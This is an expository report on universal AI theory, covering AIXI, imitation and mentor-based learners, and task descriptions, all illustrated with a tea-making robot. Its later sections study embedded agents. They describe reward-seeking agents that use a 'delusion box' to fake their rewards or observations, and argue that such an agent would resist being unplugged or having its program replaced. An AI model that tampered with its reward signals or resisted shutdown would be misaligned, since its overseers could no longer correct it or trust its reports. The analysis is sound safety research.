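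Genewein and colleagues note that the human standard also rises as technology makes people more capable, and that in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore use the individual performance of today's humans as the standard. For physical tasks, the modeller must also specify the equipment, since a person making tea with an electric kettle sets a very different standard from a person using a campfire.

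The cognitive definitions mostly leave out the use of hands. Burnell and colleagues do include motor movements, along with speech and text, in a faculty they call generation. But under the definition Genewein and colleagues use, a system with no means of lifting a kettle could qualify as AGI. This is reasonable as a view of intelligence, since people who lose the use of their hands do not become less intelligent, though they may be unable to make tea without help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) comes closer to what the tea robot needs. It treats generality as relative to a stated scope, performance standard and resource budget, and counts variation in objects, tools and bodies as part of a system's breadth.

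### Earning as much reward as a person

The standard can also be a particular person instead of a percentile. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an idealised learner eventually collects at least as much reward as its human mentor.

The learner works in episodes of a fixed number of steps. The mentor chooses every action in some episodes, and the learner does in the rest. When the learner is in charge, it takes the most probable model of the world, given everything seen so far, and follows the policy that would get the most reward in that model during the episode. The chance that the mentor takes over an episode is proportional to how much the learner expects to find out from it about the world and the mentor's behavior.

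Write $\pi^B$ for the learner's overall policy, $\pi^h$ for the mentor's, $\mu$ for the true world and $h_{<i}$ for the history before episode $i$. $V$ is now the expected reward within one episode. The theorem is that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\right] \ge 0.$$

For any margin, however small, the learner will fall short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

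In the proof, once the learner expects to gain almost no information by watching the mentor, it must already predict the consequences of the mentor's actions almost correctly. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because it keeps observing the results. It then picks the best policy according to those predictions, so it can't do noticeably worse than the mentor.

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the learner gives some probability above zero to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all computable functions as the candidates for both, in which case the theorem covers only a computable world and a computable mentor. The starting probabilities must also have finite entropy, so the learner has only a finite amount to find out. As a result, the mentor takes over less and less often, though possibly infinitely many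 times. The theorem bounds the expected sum of the squared takeover probabilities, and a probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy the bound. The mentor would then take over, on average, about 7 times in the first thousand episodes and about 14 times in the first million.

Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm extremely intractable because it has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the learner takes to catch up.

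For a robot, "human-level" in this sense is weaker than it sounds. The mentor has to choose from the learner's actions, so the tea robot is compared with a person steering its motors by remote control. If the gripper cannot hold a teacup, the person fails too, and the robot can fail and still match the person. Both values also start from the same history. If the robot smashed the only teapot last week, a person who takes over today cannot use that teapot either, so the robot could satisfy the theorem despite the damage it caused.

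### Doing what a person would have done

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) defines success by imitation rather than reward. People learn to apologise or merge into traffic mostly from what others do and say, and seldom from a numerical score. A plain-language version of the argument uses the example of learning to cook with a chef. Sometimes the chef demonstrates the next step and sometimes the learner has to do it, and the learner can't tell beforehand which it will be. The learner succeeds by doing what the chef would have done next in the learner's place.

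Ortega's ideal agent considers every program that could generate the whole lesson, including the chef's movements and the browning of the onions, and initially gives shorter programs more weight. When its turn comes, it draws an action at random from its own prediction of what comes next. It changes the weights only in response to what the world produces, not to its own actions. Suppose two programs predict the kitchen equally well, but only one predicts that the agent will add salt next. If the agent adds salt and counts this as evidence, it will favour that program without having learned anything about the kitchen.

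Let $D_t$ measure the mismatch on the agent's $t$-th turn between the probabilities of the chef's possible next moves and the probabilities with which the agent acts. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two agree exactly.) Ortega proves that

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[D_t] \le r\,C_\mu, \qquad C_\mu = -\ln w(\mu),$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the program that generates the actual world, chef included, and $r$ is an upper limit on the odds that a given turn falls to the agent and not to the chef. The lesson can go on forever and the total mismatch stays finite, so large departures from the target can happen only finitely often.

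If the chef always has exactly one next move in mind, the same bound limits the expected number of wrong moves. A 1,000-bit program with a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$ gives $C_\mu \approx 693$. If a fair coin decides whose turn it is, $r = 1$ and the agent makes at most 693 wrong moves on average, over an unlimited number of turns. If the agent acts on nine turns out of ten, $r = 9$ and the bound rises to about 6,240.

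The coin that decides whose turn it is must be independent of what the chef would do next, given what the agent has seen so far. The guarantee no longer holds if the chef demonstrates the easy steps and leaves the hard ones to the learner. Under the right conditions, the agent can learn any computable rule that turns prompts into actions. For each such rule, Ortega constructs a course of teaching in which the agent makes only finitely many large mistakes.

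Ortega says that this guarantees neither the highest reward nor safety. For example, one of the 693 wrong moves might be to pour boiling water over the battery. An imitator also copies the chef's faults, whereas Cohen and colleagues' learner can surpass its mentor. Finally, the chef's moves must have the same form as the agent's. A robot with a two-fingered gripper cannot copy a chef who pinches salt between a thumb and two fingers, no matter how well it predicts the movement.

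### Describing tasks in physical variables

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, start from the task and leave the agent's mind aside. Their world consists of variables, the values that each variable may take, rules that turn one state into the next, a starting state, and any relations that always hold. An agent is a controller plus a body, and the body is nothing more than two lists:

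$$B = \langle V_S, V_A \rangle.$$

$V_S$ contains the variables the controller can read directly, and $V_A$ contains those it can write. For the tea robot, camera pixels and joint angles are in $V_S$, and motor currents are in $V_A$. The temperature of the water is in neither unless the robot has a thermometer. All these variables are part of the world, since sensors and motors are physical objects.

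A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent, and how they communicate it is part of the task. Asking the robot aloud for tea therefore sets a different task from pressing a reward button once the tea arrives, even in the same kitchen. Thórisson and colleagues insist that every task include time and energy, because leaving them out means assuming they are infinite. A goal state must also last long enough for someone to detect it, so a cup that stands upright for an instant before tipping over does not count.

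The worked example is a vehicle on a frictionless surface. It has a mass of 2 and 10 units of energy, and must get from position 2 to beyond position 10 before time 5 with some energy left. Its controller reads the position and sets the power, up to 10. At full power, the energy runs out after one second and the vehicle coasts to the target, arriving after 2.863 seconds. At a power of 0.15, it keeps most of its energy but takes 9.865 seconds and misses the deadline. A steady power of 1.2 meets both conditions, with the vehicle arriving after about 4.9 seconds with about 4 units left. All three plans reach the target, so a measure that ignored time and energy would rate them as equally successful.

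For tea, the goal might be a full cup, between 60 and 80 °C, that arrives within the guest's reach no more than ten minutes after the request and stays there for at least a minute, with charge left in the battery. A broken teapot would be a failure state. Thórisson and colleagues admit that even washing the dishes or buying bread involves very many variables and rules, and they offer only an outline of a theory. The outline is useful for modelling a robot because it includes the body explicitly. If an engineer changes the hand, the two lists change, and so does the problem the controller must solve.

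Their description of tasks can be combined with a human standard of success. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a stated set of tasks, each with a deadline, an energy budget and permitted tools, and let $p_h(\tau)$ be the rate at which a chosen group of people succeed at task $\tau$ using their own bodies. An agent with controller $C$ and body $B$ then meets the standard if

$$P(\text{$C$ with $B$ succeeds at } \tau) \ge p_h(\tau) \quad \text{for every } \tau \in \mathcal{T}.$$

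Because the condition must hold for every task, a robot can't make up for making tea badly by playing chess well. The people it is compared with use their own hands, so the standard isn't lowered for a robot with a poor gripper. If 95 adults in 100 can make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen within ten minutes, the robot has to manage it 95 percent of the time. Of the exact versions, this one seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, but no theorem determines which $\mathcal{T}$ or which group of people to use.

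### Whether physics guarantees that a suitable program exists

A machine could arguably meet such a standard in principle. Whatever a person does in a kitchen results from physical processes in the person's body and surroundings, and a program can simulate any physical process of finite size. Therefore some program, given the same inputs as the person, would produce the same behaviour.

The argument still holds when chance is involved. A program can simulate a coin by giving heads and tails the right probabilities, without predicting each toss, and it can simulate a person who picks a cup at random in the same way. The premise about physics is harder to establish. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that there was no evidence against it, and Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that is not entirely undisputed. They name one dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed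 that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no program can simulate, possibly connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function.

Penrose's proposal would block the conclusion only if such physics occurs in the brain and changes what people do. A process that mattered for consciousness but didn't change behaviour would not affect how a person makes tea. Penrose's own case relies heavily on mathematical understanding, and mathematics is now an unpromising place to look for behaviour that programs cannot produce. Genewein and colleagues' list of work done by AI systems includes a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This work weakens Penrose's objection as a claim about tasks, though it doesn't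 refute his view of consciousness.

A cruder argument avoids the dispute. A tea-making session is finite, and a robot's sensors and motors have finitely many settings. In theory, one could therefore list every possible sequence of inputs and record next to each one the probability that a person controlling the robot would take each possible action, rounded as finely as one likes. A program can store any finite table, whatever physics produced the entries. Legg and Hutter discuss a table of this kind as an objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes by holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's. A machine that used such a table may be impossible in practice, but it is logically possible. Even if the robot received only one bit of input every tenth of a second, ten minutes would give $2^{6000}$ possible sequences, a number with more than 1,800 digits. It is therefore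 easy to prove that a suitable program exists, but the proof is almost no help in writing one.

Neither argument provides a way to find the program. Simulating a particular person from physics would require measuring that person's body in enormous detail, and measurements have finite precision. Learning by observation is limited because no single program can learn every computable behaviour, even though each such behaviour has a program. Ortega cites the result that every computable learner fails on some computable interaction, which is why the ideal imitator is not computable. A learner can still succeed on every program up to a certain length, but its own length must then grow at least in proportion to that limit.

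The arguments don't cover speed either. A program that simulates a person a million times too slowly still gives the right outputs in the right order, but it would take 19 years to make a pot of tea that takes a person ten minutes. Burnell and colleagues keep response speed separate from their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they want evaluators to measure it everywhere. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly.

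The existence of a program also does not guarantee suitable hands. In the terms of Thórisson and colleagues, the argument from physics yields a controller $C$ but no body $B$. A simulated person would send signals to the muscles of a human arm and expect signals back from human skin. The tea robot has motors instead of muscles and may have no sense of touch, so an engineer would have to translate between the program's signals and the robot's, and some of the expected signals would have no source. Even a person, who has the right controller, may drop the cup when wearing thick mittens. A better body may not be physically possible, since, as Genewein and colleagues note, not every logically possible arrangement of matter can be achieved with finite space and energy.

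## Writing down the ideal agent with a fixed boundary

AIXI combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows how likely each outcome is. Solomonoff's theory predicts data whose probabilities are unknown, provided that some program could compute them. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) joined the two by using Solomonoff's universal prior in place of the true probabilities that decision theory needs. The tea robot needs both theories because it has to work out where the cups might be and then decide what to do.

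### A kitchen the robot already knows

Suppose the robot has the program $q$ that runs its kitchen, including how its own arm behaves and how the guest gives rewards. Running $q$ on a universal Turing machine $U$ with a sequence of actions as input yields every percept that would follow. The robot can therefore simulate all action sequences up to some last step $m$ and pick the one with the largest total reward. Hutter (2003) grants in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this is unremarkable, because a completely known world makes the problem trivial.

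If the last step $m$ is the current step, the agent greedily maximizes its immediate reward. A chess program that did this would play very badly if its only reward came from winning. An infinite $m$ can make the agent put off reward forever. Hutter imagines an agent that can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, with a reward of 1 for each day off. With a lifetime of 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. With an unlimited lifetime, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and gets no reward. The simplest version of AIXI avoids this by fixing a large finite $m$.

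### Every possible kitchen at once

The robot doesn't know $q$, so AIXI considers every program that could be running the environment. Some describe kitchens with cups on the left, others kitchens with cups on the right, and most describe nothing like a kitchen.

Each program $q$ gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the probability that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program. AIXI uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Shorter programs get more weight, so the robot initially favors simple explanations without ruling any out.

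Although the programs are deterministic, the list also covers kitchens where chance plays a part. A program can contain a record of ten coin flips, which makes it ten bits longer. Each of the 1,024 possible records multiplies the program's weight by 1/1,024, which is the probability of that sequence if the coin is fair.

AIXI then discards any program that, given the actions the robot has taken, fails to reproduce every percept so far. The remaining programs keep their weights, and AIXI needs no other learning rule.

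What remains is to plan with the survivors. In the notation of this report's first section, the whole agent fits into one line, which Hutter gives in essentially this form:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $t$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life.
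- $a_t$ is the action the agent takes now. The later letters, up to $a_m$, stand for actions it might take afterwards.
- $o_t$ and $r_t$ are the observation and the reward at step $t$, and $r_t+\dots+r_m$ is the total reward from now until the end.
- $U(q, a_1\dots a_m) = o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m$ is the test that a program has to pass. It means that $U$, running $q$ on these actions, outputs exactly these percepts. For steps before $t$ the actions and percepts are the real ones, so this condition does the discarding. For later steps they are hypothetical.
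- The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that pass, which shows how plausible that particular future is.
- $\sum_{o_t r_t}$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and $\max$ takes the best action available at that point.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves the maximum, where $\max$ would return its value.

The weights become probabilities only when divided by the total weight of the surviving programs. The equation omits this division because it scales every option equally and so can't change which action is best.

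The maximisations and sums alternate in the order of events: the agent chooses $a_t$, then sees $o_t$, then chooses $a_{t+1}$. Game programs search a tree of moves in a similar way, but they assume the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, while AIXI averages over replies.

### Which cupboard to open

Suppose that in the tea problem, two programs fit everything the robot has seen so far. The cups are in the left cupboard according to the first, which is 3 bits long, and in the right cupboard according to the second, which is 5 bits long. The equation gives them weights of $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Programs for real kitchens would be far longer, but adding 1,000 bits to both would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference in length.

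The robot may open just one cupboard, and finding the cups is worth 1. It can first bend down and look through a gap in the doors, which subtracts 0.1 because the guest has to wait.

| Plan | Cups on the left (0.8) | Cups on the right (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open right | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Look, then open the cupboard with the cups | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

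AIXI looks first. The look pays only because the second choice can depend on what the robot sees, and the alternating order captures this:

$$0.8\cdot\max(1,0) + 0.2\cdot\max(0,1) - 0.1 = 0.9.$$

If the robot had to choose a cupboard before looking, the maximum would move outside the average, and looking would be worth only $\max(0.8,\,0.2) - 0.1 = 0.7$.

The equation has no separate term for exploration. The robot gathers information here because a better choice at the next step gains more reward than the delay loses. It would look first as long as looking reduced its reward by less than 0.2, the chance that opening the left cupboard at once would fail. If the second program were 9 bits long, the robot would assign the left cupboard a probability of about 0.985 and open it without looking. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with systems that get a bonus for anything new. Such a bonus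 could keep a robot watching the steam from the kettle, because the steam keeps changing shape. AIXI stops exploring once it expects that learning more would not be useful.

### What the mathematics guarantees

AIXI has the highest expected reward under the universal prior almost by definition, since it maximises that quantity. It therefore also has the highest Legg-Hutter score, provided that the score uses the same universal machine. Genewein and colleagues point out that this expected reward is an average over environments, so AIXI doesn't necessarily earn the most in each one. In the cupboard example, when the cups are on the left, a robot that opens the left cupboard without looking earns 1, while AIXI earns 0.9.

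The other solid result concerns prediction. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\xi$ be the weighted mixture of all the programs, which is what AIXI predicts with. For a predictor that only watches a sequence of bits, Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

up to a constant. Here $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities that the mixture and the true source give to the next bit being 0. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 over an unlimited time. An error larger than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be at most about 35,000 errors of that size, ever.

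Hutter shows that the same reasoning applies to an agent's percepts, given the actions it actually takes. In the long run, AIXI correctly predicts the consequences of its own behaviour, including how much reward it will get. The result doesn't extend to actions AIXI never tries. A robot that fetches chipped cups from the left cupboard every day will learn everything about that cupboard, but may stay wrong about the one on the right, which holds better cups.

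Hutter also reports a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This gives AIXI little support, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy has this property when the set of environments includes all computable ones. Any policy, even standing still, differs from a given rival in the action it chooses at some point. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the policy's action there and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

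### Success in every environment

Hutter proves that no agent can succeed in every world by describing two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one world, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. An agent can't know beforehand which world it is in, so whichever action it takes first would leave it with no reward in one of them.

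Learning to act can also be far slower than learning to predict. Suppose a locked cupboard opens to exactly one of a million codes. Trying a wrong code rules out only that code, so for any agent there is some cupboard on which it fails 999,999 times. A predictor could learn the code, which is about 20 bits long, after very few mistakes, because each mistake eliminates about half of the remaining weight. The best general bound for actions grows like $2^{K(\mu)}$, while the bound for prediction grows like $K(\mu)$. Hutter concludes that useful guarantees for agents need further assumptions about the environment.

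In 2003 Hutter expected that AIXI would at least come to act optimally in the long run in every environment of practical relevance. Laurent Orseau proved, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that it fails to do so in some computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to too little exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start using what it knows early, when it still relies heavily on its prior. If it then stops exploring, it keeps its initial biases.

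Other agents do better on this measure because they explore more. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds phases of deliberate exploration, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of predicting percepts. AIQI provably ends up within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if its hypotheses include a grain of truth.

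It isn't clear that this kind of optimality is desirable in a robot. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they will very probably be harmful or dangerous. The measure also ignores damage already done, as the comparison with a human mentor does, so a robot that has locked itself out of the kitchen can still pass easily. AIXI would be less likely to try the door only to find out what it does, which seems preferable when the robot has no other kitchen to use.

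### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the universal machine $U$. The choice of $U$ hardly matters for prediction, because changing it alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound can hold for AIXI. Their clearest example is a prior they call dogmatic.

Pick any computable policy $\pi$, for instance standing still by the door. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves just like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. Then mix the two:

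$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This $\xi'$ is itself a universal mixture. It gives some weight to every computable environment, and it corresponds to a universal machine on which the program for $\nu$ is very short.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that standing still is worth 0.05, because the robot gets a small reward for saving its battery, and that making tea would really be worth close to 1. The robot gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/1.01$, or about 99 percent. If it moves, it expects at most $0.01/1.01 \approx 0.0099$, which is less than 0.05, so it stays by the door.

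The robot will also stand still forever. While it does, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probabilities to every percept, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. It could test the threat only by moving, which the threat keeps it from doing. The same construction works for any computable policy that the robot expects to earn more than $\varepsilon$. The change of machine that causes this is small in one direction, because programs for the original machine become only about 7 bits longer on the new one.

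Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and an engineer who built AIXI on an ordinary programming language would be unlikely to choose a dogmatic prior by accident. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a short program be enough to translate in each direction between the machine and some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

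An agent that plans with a mixture over environments still approaches optimal behaviour if, in each of them, every mistake can be undone and the current state contains all the relevant information, and if the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. A kitchen with breakable cups fails the first condition. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, in which an agent is "most intelligent" only relative to a chosen machine. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the original claim, because Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a theory without parameters.

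### Where the body sits

Hutter defines the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot read or change. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes AIXI's environment as a machine with an input tape and an output tape.

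The tea robot's cameras, wheels, fingers and battery belong to the environment machine, so AIXI can learn about them as it learns about cupboards. If a wrist joint sticks, programs that model a sticking wrist soon predict the camera images better than the others, and AIXI plans around the fault. But AIXI's calculation takes place on the private tape, and no program on its list can erase a symbol there, slow the calculation down or cut the two shared tapes. The list therefore has no program for a kitchen in which steam reaches the processor and changes the next action, and no evidence can add one.

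The closest thing to death in this model is an end to the agent's percepts. Some programs produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. One can interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. Leike and Hutter treat it mainly as a technical device, and their proofs don't depend on this interpretation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works out the interpretation's consequences as part of extending AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. Even under this interpretation, death ends the stream of percepts but leaves the agent's policy intact.

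Hutter imagines an interface rich enough for a real body, with a video camera for input. Percepts would be tens of thousands of bits long, and the agent would live for about $2^{32}$ steps, or about 13 years at ten steps a second. Only a tiny fraction of the possible camera images could occur in that time, so AIXI can't count on ever seeing the same image twice and has to find general rules. A rich interface also makes every task harder. To play noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor, for example, an agent must first learn to see and to draw.

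### Agents that can run flat

Hutter acknowledges that the predictors, gamblers, optimisers and learners in his examples mostly have no bodies. His short passage on robots that can die is partly reassuring. A robot with a damaged arm gets less reward, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to look after its hardware, and nobody has to add self-maintenance as a separate goal.

But the robot can't learn from running out of charge, because it may work perfectly until the charge is almost gone and then stop for good. Suppose the charge has fallen from 100 to 10 percent with no effect on the robot's performance. Two programs fit this history equally well: a shorter one in which the charge makes no difference, and one 10 bits longer in which everything stops when the charge reaches zero. AIXI then gives the second program, which is the true one, a probability of about one in a thousand.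 If going to the charger would reduce its expected future reward by 1 percent, the robot will keep making tea. This reasoning is correct given the universal prior, but it lets the battery run out.

Hutter concludes that a robot in the real world can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, which he says "may not be that rudimentary at all". Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour and internal rewards tied to the condition of their organs, and many have a protected childhood. Hutter imagines an ASIMO robot with an AIXI brain and a reward that depends on its battery. He also gives it a teacher at first, because he expects it would otherwise run out of power. He leaves open whether such a robot could learn self-preservation or would need part of it built in.

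Built-in abilities fit awkwardly with a theory that is supposed to need no prior knowledge of the world. A reflex that sends the robot to its charger either overrides the equation or amounts to a different prior. Hutter suggests supplying knowledge through the percepts instead. If the first percept contains some text $z$, the relevant complexity falls from $K(\mu)$ to roughly $K(\mu|z)$, the length of the shortest program for the environment when $z$ is available as input. A maintenance manual that explains what happens at zero charge would greatly shorten the program needed to describe the true environment. He admits that this makes it harder to distinguish building a skill in from teaching it. The robot also has to understand the manual, and if the manual arrives as raw camera images, the robot must learn to read it before the battery runs out.

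## Testing what fails when the ideal agent is given a body

AIXI does its calculations on a private tape, and a robot has nothing like it. A modeller can test how much of the theory depends on that tape by exposing the agent's program, inputs, memory, goal and continued existence to the environment, one at a time. Some of the results are theorems and one is a simulation. Others are only arguments or thought experiments, partly because nobody can run AIXI itself.

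### A trade that depends on the robot's program

Botworld is a simulated grid in which each robot runs on a small computer made of registers, and robots in the same cell can read one another's registers. The Precommitment game, a 2014 thought experiment, puts two robots in this grid for five steps. Rob, in the left cell, carries cargo worth \$1, and Omega, in the right cell, carries cargo worth \$100. The player's score is the value of whatever the robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will swap cargoes only if it reads Rob's first eight registers and finds a short, transparent program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next step and do nothing else. So Rob has to move right, replace its own program with that one, drop its cargo, pick up Omega's and return to the left cell.

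A small hand-written program wins this game. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most time $t$ per step, can't win it. Suppose it runs on Rob's computer, with one register for percepts and another for actions. Its own program still fills the registers that Omega reads, however large $l$ and $t$ are and however often the game repeats. Code for the game exists, but AIXItl is far too slow to run, so this failure is a deduction, not an experimental result.

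In AIXI's equation, the percepts depend only on the environment's program and the actions ($U(q, a_1\dots a_m)$), so two agents that send the same actions to the same environment must receive the same percepts. In Botworld, the percepts also depend on the program $p$ in the robot's registers, and AIXItl has no action that changes $p$. Its predictions can still be correct. After enough repetitions, it would expect that none of its outputs leads to a trade. The tea robot would have the same problem in a kitchen where the kettle's socket stays off until a scan of the robot's software shows that a certified boiling routine controls the robot.

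A variant of the game involves no inspection of code. Rob and Omega earn 2 each if they cooperate. Rob can earn 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but has to do a long calculation to find out how. If Omega defects, both earn 1. Omega defects whenever Rob's computer warms up. AIXItl searches through a vast number of programs at every step, so its computer is always hot and it earns 1, whereas a program that computes less would earn 2.

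Defenders of AIXI objected that people also can't rewrite their brains or stop them from giving off heat. This is true, but AIXItl is supposed to be the ideal agent for its size, and here a much smaller program beats it.

If AIXItl's output is connected to its program registers, which is the obvious repair, the machine may no longer be running AIXItl after the first step, so the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply. An agent that has not yet learned what its registers do would also probably overwrite itself with junk. To prevent this, one defender proposed a virtual machine, in which AIXItl runs inside an outer program and each of its actions is a complete new program for the robot. The outer program backs up AIXItl, runs the new program and then restores the backup. AIXItl has to write these programs in a restricted language, in which every program eventually stops and none can reach the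 backup.

This should work against Omega, which reads only eight registers. It also refutes the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never rewrite its code. But the backup now plays the role of the private tape. AIXItl cannot choose to change the backup, and the agent would be gone if Omega erased it or steam got into it.

Other defenders argued that AIXI could learn from evidence that it is a physical machine. Suppose the tea robot passes a mirror and sees an arm that moves whenever it sends a command. Programs that describe a robot in a kitchen will soon predict its camera images best. None of these programs can represent steam changing the agent's next action, but one can approximate this by ignoring the agent's actions once the steam arrives and predicting that the arm moves by some other rule. An agent that gave such a program enough weight would avoid steam.

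But the agent needs this weight before the accident. Until steam gets in, the program makes the same predictions as a shorter one in which steam is harmless, just as a draining battery looks harmless until it is empty. A program on the list can also contain only an approximation of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. The defenders seem right about what AIXI can represent but too optimistic about what it would learn in time. Other researchers change the model instead. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from an agent that its environment computes and can modify. A variant of AIXI called joint AIXI predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

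### Control over one's own sensors

A robot with hands can change what reaches its sensors. It could hold a photograph of a full teacup in front of its camera, or solder a wire onto the line that carries its reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents all such tricks with a "delusion box", a program $d_t$ that the agent can rewrite at every step. The program takes the world's output $o^e_t$, which here includes the reward, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$.

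The agent still correctly maximises a utility computed from $o_t$, but the designer cared about $o^e_t$, and the agent can now make the two differ. Ring and Orseau work out what four kinds of ideal agent would do.

A **reward-seeking agent**, such as AIXI, sets its reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

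$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A robot that averages 0.6 from making tea honestly would use the box by the time it is about 71 percent sure the box exists. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent, so doing the job better delays the cheating but doesn't prevent it.

A **goal-seeking agent** gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose making tea takes 600 steps and faking an image of a full cup takes one. The agent prefers the fake if $P$ exceeds $2^{1-600}$, which is less than one in $10^{180}$.

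A **prediction-seeking agent** earns utility for each correct prediction of its next observation. It sets the box to a constant output, which makes all its later predictions correct. Both this agent and the goal-seeker have to replace their real observations with false ones, so they can no longer see the kitchen, but the reward-seeker still can.

Only the **knowledge-seeking agent**, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, has no lasting use for the box. It learns nothing about the outside world from a false observation that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Their suggestion is hard to accept for a robot that should make tea, since it would keep studying the cupboards after finding the cups. In 2013, Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the 2011 agent can mistake noise for information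 and might stare at a detuned television forever, which one could fairly call self-delusion. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) defines a successor and proves that it doesn't count noise as information.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's program as well. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a program that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to 0. The reward-seeker gets a reward of 1 at every step until something replaces its original program, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. The tea robot would try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, whether or not it made tea.

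Most of these results are "statements" with "arguments", not theorems. The best reply is to give the agent a utility function that depends on its actions as well as its observations. The history records that the robot sent the command to hold up the photograph, so the function can score everything after that as 0. The designer must then be able to recognise every action that tampers with an input, which is difficult when the robot has ten fingers and many tools.

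### A memory that the world can edit

AIXI discards every program that fails to reproduce its past percepts, which is safe only if the record of the past is true. If someone changes one entry in the tea robot's log to say that the left cupboard was empty, the robot will discard every program with cups in that cupboard, including the correct one. Looking elsewhere will not bring the correct program back as long as the false entry remains.

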